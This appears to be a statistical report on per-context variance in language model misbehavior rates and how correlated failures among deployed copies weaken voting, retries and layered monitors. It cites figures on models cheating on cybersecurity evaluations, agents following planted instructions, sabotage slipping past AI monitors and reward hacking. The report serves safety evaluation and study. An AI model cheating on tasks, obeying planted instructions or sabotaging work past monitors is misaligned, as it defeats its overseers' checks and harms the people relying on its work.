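# Per-sample and per-context variance in language model misbehavior rates

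## What a reported misbehavior rate averages over

A language model's misbehavior rate is the share of test runs in which it does something it should not, such as cheating on a task or giving out dangerous instructions. Testers measure it by running the model many times, usually in many different situations. A rate of 10 percent could come from a constant-rate model, which misbehaves in one run out of ten in every situation, or from an all-or-nothing model, which misbehaves in every run in a tenth of the situations and never in the rest. Real models fall between these extremes, and where they fall affects, among other things, whether many deployed copies of a model misbehave at the same time.

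Published misbehavior rates usually pool all the runs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in July 2026, gives the percentage of runs in which each model attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating here means going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. GPT-5.4's rate would be the same whether those 67 runs were spread across all the tasks or concentrated in a few on which it cheats nearly every time.

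### Why one context gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, which changes the probabilities at the next step, so an unlikely pick early on can change the rest of the output. Runs of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools, diverge even more because different commands return different results.

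A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Outputs often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) ran a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The runs differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded sum. Once the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

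A *context* is everything the model receives before it acts: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, documents, tool outputs and earlier turns. A *sample* is one output, or one complete run, that the model produces at random in a given context. The *per-context rate*, p(x), is the probability that a sample in context x misbehaves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk.

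A single output either misbehaves or does not, so it cannot show p(x). Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With one temperature-zero reply per request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature one, 74.0 percent got at least one. An automated judge graded the replies and had 10,000 chances per request to make an error, so some of that 74 percent may be grading mistakes. Still, many of these requests probably had a rate above zero that one reply would not have shown.

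The *overall rate*, μ, is the average of p(x) over a stated distribution of contexts, and testers usually report this figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and μ is the average over that population. A test estimates μ only for the population its questions were drawn from. Users of a deployed model may bring contexts from a different population, as Jones and colleagues point out, and μ will then generally differ.

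### Splitting the variance

Score a sample Y = 1 if it misbehaves and Y = 0 if it does not. Pick a context at random, then take one sample in it. Write E for an average over contexts. The chance that Y = 1 is E[p], which is μ. Since Y is only ever 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the total variance of Y is

μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

Now hold the context fixed. Within context x, Y is a biased coin with variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaging over contexts gives the *within-context variance*:

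E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²].

The rates themselves also differ from one context to another. Their variance is the *between-context variance*:

Var(p) = E[p²] − μ².

Adding the two cancels E[p²] and leaves the total:

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. Miller uses it to calculate error bars for test scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the same formulas for yes-or-no outcomes and calls the within-context part "prediction variance" and the between-context part "data variance". The total variance on the left side depends only on the overall rate μ, so models with the same μ can differ only in how that variance divides between the two parts.

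The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the between-context share:

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ)).

This ratio is 0 if the model fails at the same rate in every context, and 1 if it always fails in some contexts and never fails in the rest. Medical researchers have long used it because they often assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment and need to know how alike the people in each are. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes the same endpoints, with members of a cluster statistically independent at 0 and all observations in a cluster identical at 1.

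ρ is a correlation in the ordinary sense as well. Take two independent samples from one randomly chosen context. Both misbehave with probability E[p²], so their covariance is E[p²] − μ², which is Var(p) again, and dividing by the variance of a single sample gives ρ. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* starts from the correlation and arrives at the variance ratio, on the assumption that observations are independent once the cluster is fixed. Separate runs of a model from the same context fit that assumption well.

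Both μ and ρ depend on the test's mix of contexts as well as on the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of samples on every coding task and never in casual conversation. If half of a test's contexts are coding tasks and half are casual conversations, μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.11. Testing the same model only on coding tasks gives μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0, because every context has the same rate.

The split also depends on how narrowly testers define a context. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of test scores into variance between test items, between wordings of the same item, and between runs of the same wording. Suppose each task has ten wordings, and a model always fails under one of them and never under the other nine. If each exact wording is a context, ρ is 1. If testers treat the task as the context and pick a wording at random for each run, the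 model's failure rate is one in ten on every task, and ρ is 0. This report counts the wording as part of the context, so the correct value here is 1, but a published breakdown "by task" may not count it.

Temperature also changes how the variance divides between and within questions. In an example of Miller's, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at temperature one its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each chance below one half becomes 0. The between-question variance rises to 1/4, the within-question variance falls to zero, and ρ is 1. The average score stays at one half in this example, but temperature can also change the average. If misbehavior depended on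 a single token with probability 0.1 in every context, temperature zero would lower the rate from 10 percent to zero.

Wang found this kind of shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation was between questions at temperature 0.2 and between answers to the same question at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. So a value of ρ means little unless the tester also states the sampling settings.

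### Four models that score 10 percent

At μ = 0.1 the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the constant-rate model, p(1 − p) is 0.09 in every context and the rate does not vary, so all the variance is within contexts. For the all-or-nothing model, p(1 − p) is 0 in every context and the variance of the rates is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so all the variance is between contexts.

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe models in between. It is a family of distributions for quantities that run from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its variance is the mean times one minus the mean, divided by a + b + 1. If the per-context rates follow a beta distribution, then,

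ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

With the mean held fixed, smaller parameters push the rates out towards 0 and 1.

| Distribution of p(x) | Within-context variance | Between-context variance | ρ | Contexts that fail more often than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every context | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Beta(0.9, 8.1) | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 in a tenth of contexts, 0 in the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 10% |

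Under Beta(0.9, 8.1), almost every context carries some risk of failure, and almost none fails nearly every time. About 62 percent of contexts have a rate below 0.1, only one in ten has a rate below 0.01, and about 5 percent have a rate above 0.3. Contexts that fail more often than not produce under 2 percent of all failures. This model is much closer to the constant-rate model than to the all-or-nothing one, although its rates still vary widely in relative terms, with a context at 0.3 failing thirty times as often as one at 0.01.

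A Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution of rates is quite different. Roughly half of all contexts have a rate below one in a thousand, so the model is practically safe there. In about 8 percent of contexts, the model fails more often than not, and these contexts account for 57 percent of the failures. Chance still has a large effect on whether a given run fails. Only 1.4 percent of contexts have a rate above 0.9, and a fifth have a rate between 0.1 and 0.9, where one run poorly predicts the next.

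Accuracy data give some support for this shape. Wang sorted models by overall accuracy, pooled the answers of models with similar scores, and found that accuracy on individual questions roughly follows Beta(m, 1 − m), where m is the mean accuracy. For m = 0.1, this is Beta(0.1, 0.9). The two parameters add up to 1, so the formula implies ρ = 0.5 for any mean. However, Wang's data only measure whether answers are correct, and misbehavior may not follow the same curve. The fit also varies across models. Stronger models tended to have question-level accuracies more concentrated near 0 and 1 than weaker ones, which would mean a higher ρ.

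### Why one sample per context cannot tell them apart

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 contexts independently and takes one sample in each. With the constant-rate model, each result is a failure with probability 0.1. With the all-or-nothing model, each result is a failure exactly when the tester happens to have drawn one of the bad contexts, which again has probability 0.1. In general the probability of a failure is the average of p(x) over all the contexts the tester might have drawn, and that average is μ. The results are independent because the draws are. Any particular list of n results with k failures in it therefore has probability

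μ^k (1 − μ)^(n − k),

and the distribution of p(x) does not appear in the formula except through μ. For all four models in the table the tester should expect 100 failures, give or take about 9.5. No statistical method can separate them on these data, and a million contexts would do no better than a thousand. They would only pin down μ more exactly.

The constant-rate model also produces a list of ones and zeros in which some contexts fail and others pass, so such a list does not show that a model is safe in some contexts and unsafe in others. The spread of the results estimates the total variance, which is 0.09 in every row of the table.

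Jones and colleagues define two measures that show what an average rate leaves out. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when a model gives one random output to each of n queries. For ten freshly drawn contexts, it averages 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, for all four models. *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose rate exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, it ranges from zero to 10 percent across the models, as the last column of the table shows. One sample per context is enough to estimate the average aggregate risk but not to estimate the behavior frequency. According to Angell and colleagues, existing safety tests mostly draw one or a few outputs per input.

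A tester can sometimes learn more by looking at the contexts as well as the scores. If all 100 failures came from tasks that were impossible to solve, the tester could reasonably infer that impossible tasks have a higher failure rate. This inference treats similar contexts as rough repeats of one another, so it can reveal differences between groups of contexts but not within a group. If the failure rate on impossible tasks is 40 percent, for example, the data do not show whether the model fails in 40 percent of runs on each task or in every run on 40 percent of the tasks.

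Sampling each context more than once makes it possible to estimate how much the misbehavior rate varies between contexts. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that, for a population of coins with unknown biases p, flipping each coin t times gives information about the averages of p, p², up to p^t, and nothing beyond them. One sample per context therefore gives only the average of p, while two also give the average of p², which is all we need to calculate ρ once μ is known. With two samples in each context, both would misbehave in 1 percent of contexts for the constant-rate model, 1.9 percent under Beta(0.9, 8.1), 5.5 percent under Beta(0.1, 0.9), and 10 percent for the all-or-nothing model. Testers who run each task several times already have this information, but their readers can't recover it if they publish only the pooled percentage.

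## How the split determines whether copies fail together

A deployed language model usually runs as many *copies* at once, which are separate instances with the same weights. The intraclass correlation ρ and how much context the copies share determine whether they tend to misbehave at the same time.

### Two copies in one context

When two copies run in the same randomly chosen context, both misbehave with probability E[p²], as the previous section showed for any two independent samples. By the definition of ρ, this means that

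P(both fail) = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ).

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) uses the same relation for correct answers. The first term, μ², is the rate at which two copies would both fail if they failed independently, and the second, ρμ(1 − μ), is the increase due to their shared context. At μ = 0.1 the sum is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, which ranges from 1 percent for the constant-rate model (ρ = 0) to 10 percent for the all-or-nothing model (ρ = 1).

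Dividing by μ gives the chance that the second copy fails given that the first has failed, which is μ + ρ(1 − μ). For the four example models of the previous section, with ρ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, this is 10, 19, 55 and 100 percent. So if an operator catches one copy of the constant-rate model misbehaving, the others are no more likely to misbehave than before, whereas with the all-or-nothing model every other copy in that context is misbehaving too.

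The formula assumes that the copies are independent once the context is fixed. Liu warns that hidden reuse of server state, or feedback from one call to the next, could break this assumption. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed published logs of repeated attempts at the same problems and found almost no dependence between attempts beyond what each problem's difficulty explains.

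The second term can be large in practice. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of one model both failed on 36.3 percent of missions, compared with the 14.6 percent expected if their failures were independent. These figures imply that each instance failed on 36 to 40 percent of missions and that the correlation between them was about 0.92. The correlation appeared both when one agent handed its work to the other, where a first error could have caused the second, and when the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's output.

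### Copies in different contexts

If each copy instead gets its own independently drawn context, the chance that both fail is the average of p(x) times the average of p(x′), which is μ². At μ = 0.1 this is 1 percent for every model, including the all-or-nothing one. Correlated failure therefore requires both a high ρ and the same or similar contexts.

Most deployed copies fall somewhere in between, with part of the context in common and part of it their own. Call the common part z, and suppose that the rest of each context is drawn independently once z is fixed. Let r(z) be the average misbehavior rate over all contexts that contain z. Then both copies fail with probability E[r(z)²], and the correlation between their failures is

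Var(r) / (μ(1 − μ)).

This is never more than ρ, because r(z) averages out the variation in p(x) that comes from the rest of the context. It equals ρ when z is the whole context, and it is zero when the average rate is the same for every z. The common part can be any feature the contexts share, such as an impossible task, and doesn't have to be a literal piece of text.

Whether copies fail together depends on which part of the context triggers the failure. Two models that each either always fail or never fail in a given context both have ρ = 1. One fails whenever the user makes a certain kind of request, whatever the system prompt. The other fails under one system prompt in ten, whatever the user asks. If an operator runs thousands of copies with one system prompt and unrelated users, the first model's copies fail independently, while the second model's copies all fail or all behave. The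 operator can't tell from ρ alone which to expect.

### How copies come to share a context

Copies share context most directly through the system prompt, since an operator normally puts the same one at the start of every conversation in a product. Agents that developers set up to check one another often have even more in common. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that even agents built on different base models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some training data. Its three-agent reliability model therefore attributes part of each agent's failure probability to a shared cause that makes all three fail at once.

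Copies can also encounter the same things while they work, such as a web page that many of them read or an outage in a service they all use. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on how similar agents can react to common information at the same time and spread each other's errors through a network.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across 16 models, agents followed planted instructions in 11.1 percent of the runs that contained them and mishandled a technical fault in 49.7 percent of the runs that contained one. An agent might, for instance, repeat a change to an app's data without checking whether the first attempt had worked. Both figures were zero in matching runs without these hazards. These are averages over models and tasks, so they do not give ρ for any one model,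 but they suggest that a single event could raise the failure rate of many copies at once.

Suppose 10,000 copies work on unrelated tasks, and a service they all depend on is down for one hour in every hundred. During the outage, each copy has a 50 percent chance of mishandling it, independently of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.5 percent, or 50 copies an hour, but in 99 of the hours no copies fail this way, and in the remaining hour about 5,000 do. Across all hours, the correlation between any two copies' failures is about 0.5, even though chance alone decides which copies fail during the outage.

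Copies of a model also have the same habits when responding to a shared context. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used the cooperative card game Hanabi to test whether models could work out what a teammate was doing. Copies of one model were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of this excess arose because some teammates were harder to read than others, which alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. When a teammate had received no hint, most samples answered "A", the first convention on the list. The shared transcript explained only part of the agreement.

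### How many copies fail at once

Suppose N copies run in groups of m, where each group shares one context and the groups' contexts are drawn independently. The expected number of failures is Nμ for any ρ. To find the variance, start with one group. Each of its m copies contributes a variance of μ(1 − μ), and each of its m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρμ(1 − μ). The total for the group is mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which Bay and Yearick prove for repeated attempts at one problem. There are N/m independent groups, so their variances add up to

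Nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. When every copy has its own context, m = 1, so the factor is 1 and ρ drops out.

With 10,000 copies and μ = 0.1, the expected number of failures is always 1,000. The standard deviation around it is as follows.

| ρ | Each copy in its own context | 100 contexts of 100 copies | All copies in one context |
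|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 42 | 301 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 99 | 949 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 213 | 2,121 |
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

With 100 contexts of 100 copies, the constant-rate model nearly always produces between 940 and 1,060 failures. In the all-or-nothing model, all the copies in a context fail together. About ten contexts fail, with a standard deviation of three, so the number of failures usually lies between 400 and 1,600. An operator who planned for 1,000 failures would probably cope in either case.

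The result changes when all 10,000 copies share one context. The constant-rate model still produces about 1,000 failures. The all-or-nothing model has a 90 percent chance of producing none and a 10 percent chance of producing 10,000, so its average is still 1,000.

Even a small ρ has a visible effect when many copies share a context. At ρ = 0.01, sharing one context among all 10,000 copies gives about the same standard deviation in the number of failures as ρ = 1 with groups of 100. But the worst case is much milder than in the all-or-nothing model. If μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.03 across contexts, so most contexts would produce between 400 and 1,600 failures. Most of the copies can fail together only if the model fails more than half the time in some contexts.

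### Votes, retries and layered safeguards

Developers often run a model several times on the same input and take the majority result. With five copies, the vote fails if at least three copies fail. For the constant-rate model the probability is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0086,

or 0.86 percent. With the all-or-nothing model the five copies always agree, and the vote fails 10 percent of the time, exactly as often as a single copy.

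The same difference affects layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten different safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The same arithmetic applies to ten copies of one model checking the same piece of work. The table gives the results for the four example models and the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs.

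| Distribution of p(x) | ρ | Majority of five fails | All ten copies fail | At least one failure in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every context | 0 | 0.86% | 1 in 10 billion | 99.5% |
| Beta(0.9, 8.1) | 0.1 | 2.9% | 1 in 59,000 | 83% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 8.4% | 1 in 76 | 37% |
| 1 in a tenth of contexts, 0 in the rest | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 10% |

Ten copies lose most of their value as protection well before ρ reaches 1. Even at ρ = 0.1, when the copies are nearly independent by most standards, all ten fail together more than 100,000 times as often as they would if they were fully independent.

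Liu shows that as the number of votes grows, the majority's result in each context approaches certain success if the model fails there less than half the time, and certain failure if it fails more than half the time. For Beta(0.1, 0.9), the model fails more than half the time in about 8 percent of contexts, so adding votes cannot push the overall failure rate below about 8 percent.

Voting can even raise the failure rate. A model that fails in 60 percent of samples in one sixth of contexts, and never elsewhere, again has μ = 0.1. A majority vote of five fails 68 percent of the time in the bad contexts, which raises the overall failure rate to 11.4 percent. With unlimited votes it would rise to 16.7 percent. This model's ρ is 0.56, close to the value for Beta(0.1, 0.9), where voting helps slightly. Therefore μ and ρ are not enough to predict the failure rate under voting exactly. For three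 votes with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, Liu's formulas give a range of 5.95 to 10.45 percent.

Research on competition mathematics has found the same limit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) divides the number of attempts by the design effect and calculates that, at an average error correlation (ρ) of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. It also rejects giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy as a remedy. Bay and Yearick point out that the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, however many attempts there are.

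Retries are much like votes. If an operator detects a failure and retries in the same context, the retry fails 10 percent of the time with the constant-rate model and every time with the all-or-nothing model. The operator would have to change the context to get a different result from the all-or-nothing model.

### When one failure is enough and when many must coincide

For some harms, a single failure is enough. If one copy publishes a secret key, it makes little difference whether 49 others do the same. Over 50 runs in one context, the constant-rate model causes this kind of harm 99.5 percent of the time and the all-or-nothing model 10 percent of the time. Bay and Yearick prove that, at a given average rate, the chance of at least one correct answer is highest when ρ is 0, and the same result holds for failures. The all-or-nothing model fails just as often overall, but its failures are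 concentrated in a few contexts, where those after the first add nothing to this kind of harm.

Other harms occur only when many copies fail together. Sabotage might succeed only if most of a group of AI monitors miss it, and a bank might survive a hundred bad trades but not ten thousand. For these harms, the all-or-nothing model is far more dangerous than the constant-rate model. The chance that at least half of 10,000 copies in one context fail is 10 percent under the all-or-nothing model, about 8 percent under Beta(0.1, 0.9), and 0.3 percent under Beta(0.9, 8.1). Under the constant-rate model it is practically zero, because 5,000 failures would be 133 standard deviations above the mean.

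In 50 runs, the constant-rate model has a 12 percent chance of at least eight failures and a 6 percent chance of at least nine. The all-or-nothing model has a 10 percent chance of each. Disaster is therefore more likely under the constant-rate model if eight or fewer failures are enough to cause it, and more likely under the all-or-nothing model if it takes nine or more.

If every run has its own independent context, the split has no effect on whether runs fail together, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs is 99.5 percent for both models. The expected harm also doesn't depend on ρ if each failure does the same amount of damage regardless of how many others occur, because the expected number of failures depends only on μ.

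An attacker who can choose the context needs ten attempts on average to make the constant-rate model misbehave, whichever prompt they use. Searching for a better prompt helps against the all-or-nothing model, because a prompt that works once will work every time, on every copy that receives it.

### The same problem in software reliability

Software engineers studied much of this in the 1980s while working on N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement, with two programs that disconnected the system if they disagreed by too much. If versions failed independently, two programs that each failed on one in a thousand inputs would both fail on the same input only once in a million.

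Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too optimistic. They imagined a population of programmers and defined θ(x) as the share of their programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, their joint failure rate is therefore the square of the mean of θ plus the variance of θ. This is the formula for two copies in one context, with θ in place of p. The variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input that ever arises. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely for real programs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

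They explained the result with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. The coins don't affect each other, and are correlated only because they are under the same condition.

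Small variations in θ can matter a great deal for very reliable systems. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but it would fall more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting the rate below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

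These numbers were hypothetical. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss their programs with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

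Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Several needed to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their code differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first program failed every time the second did.

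Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in this experiment groups of three programs with a majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods. Each method then has its own function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the joint failure rate is the product of the two average rates plus the covariance of the two functions. Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this for a real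 system, but they expected different methods to have at least somewhat different weak points.

The same formula applies when a developer has one AI model check another. The result then depends on how much the two models' bad contexts overlap. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, replacing one agent's model with another vendor's reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

A finished program either always fails on a given input or never does, and chance enters only when a programmer writes it. Identical copies of one program therefore don't protect against a design fault, as Littlewood and colleagues note. Copies of a language model have identical weights, but each run is a new random draw, so they can disagree in the same context. θ(x) describes variation among programmers, while p(x) describes the randomness of a single model.

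The other difference is that an N-version system always sends the same input to every version, while deployed copies of a model mostly serve different users. Even small differences in circumstances can make one copy fail when another does not. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy kept the system going through 82 percent of software-caused failures, because many faults appeared only in particular states that the two machines did not reach together.

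Code written by language models combines the two cases, since each program is one sample from a model and its behavior is fixed once it is written. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

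A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the failures unique to one program, but groups whose programs shared a mistake kept failing on the same inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from the same model with programs from different ones, using 12 models and 224 problems. When all the programs came from one model, voting among three programs achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 24 percent. Mixing models raised this to 44 percent in both cases. But single-model groups of five still solved more problems, 94 percent against 91 percent for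 the mixed groups. This may be because stronger models had more programs that passed the initial tests. When a weaker model is added to the mix, its extra errors can outweigh the benefit of its independence.

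## The case that failures are mostly random from sample to sample

Researchers disagree about how large ρ is for current models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that chance matters more than many people assume. They ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They expect more of the second on long and difficult tasks, and compare such failures to industrial accidents. In their blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

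They give two reasons why failures would be mostly random from sample to sample, but test neither directly. First, a language model does not pursue goals by default. Training has to give it the right goal and also make it pursue that goal effectively, which may be just as hard. Second, small random differences build up over a run unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo its actions.

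Hägele and colleagues limit their argument for randomness to goals that nobody trained for. If developers reward the wrong thing in training, they expect a more capable model to pursue it more consistently. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

### Error incoherence and its relation to ρ

Hägele and colleagues put the same question to the same model many times. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. With squared error, the two parts add up:

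error = bias² + variance.

*Error incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers vary from sample to sample but are right on average.

As before, each sample scores 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, and the target is 0. In a context where the model misbehaves at rate p, the average squared error is p. The average score is also p, so bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the average squared error gives an incoherence of 1 − p.

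For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing. The average variance is the within-context variance, which is (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), and the average error is μ. Pooled incoherence is therefore

(1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) / μ = (1 − ρ)(1 − μ).

This is the chance that a second run in the same context does not fail, given that the first did. It is consistent with the paper's remark that resampling often fixes a model's failures.

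| Model | μ | ρ | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in 0.1% of runs in every context | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Always fails in 0.1% of contexts, never in the rest | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails in 10% of runs in every context | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Beta(0.9, 8.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Always fails in 10% of contexts, never in the rest | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails in 90% of runs in every context | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

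In any one context, rare failures are incoherent by definition, because variance makes up more than half of the error whenever the model fails less than half the time. If a model sabotages its task in 1 percent of runs in some context, its incoherence there is 0.99, even if it carries out each sabotage carefully and competently.

Across many contexts, incoherence depends on how the failures are spread. The first two models in the table are equally safe on average, but one has an incoherence near 1 and the other has 0. When μ is small, incoherence is close to 1 − ρ, so it measures the split well for rare misbehavior. It works less well for common failures. The model in the last row has an incoherence of only 0.1, although its rate is the same in every context and ρ is 0.

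### How closely the paper's own measures match

The formula holds exactly for SWE-Bench, one of the paper's benchmarks, in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and unit tests check the result. Hägele and colleagues score each unit test as passed or failed and use squared error, so a test that fails at rate p has an incoherence of 1 − p. Here ρ is the correlation between a unit test's results in two runs of the same task, weighting each task equally.

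The Brier score, one of the multiple-choice measures, applies squared error to the probabilities of all the options, so it also counts variation in which wrong answer the model picks. If a model is always wrong on a four-option question but chooses at random among the three wrong options, its incoherence is 1/3. If the only outcomes were right and wrong, its incoherence would be 0.

The main multiple-choice results use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. Suppose a question has two options and each run gives one definite answer, which the calculation treats as a probability of nearly 1. With the paper's settings, a model that is wrong in 40 percent of runs has an incoherence above 0.999, compared with 0.6 under squared error. A model that is wrong in 60 percent of runs has 0.67, compared with 0.4.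 The KL version counts almost all error as variance until the wrong answer becomes the more common one. Hägele and colleagues report the same qualitative trends for all their measures, but a high KL figure does not by itself mean a low ρ.

On GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), the variance Hägele and colleagues report includes variation between contexts as well as chance. For each question, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each set. Their SWE-Bench runs and safety questions used plain resampling.

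### Results on reasoning length

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all since superseded. They took at least 30 samples per question, running each of 500 SWE-Bench tasks 30 times and using 5,700 questions from MMLU. To check that 30 was enough, they took 100 samples per GPQA question from o3-mini. The overall estimates settled at around 30 samples, though estimates for single questions might not.

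Questions were sorted by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took, and divided into equal groups. Incoherence rose with length on every benchmark. On GPQA, the trend was almost identical for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On SWE-Bench, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

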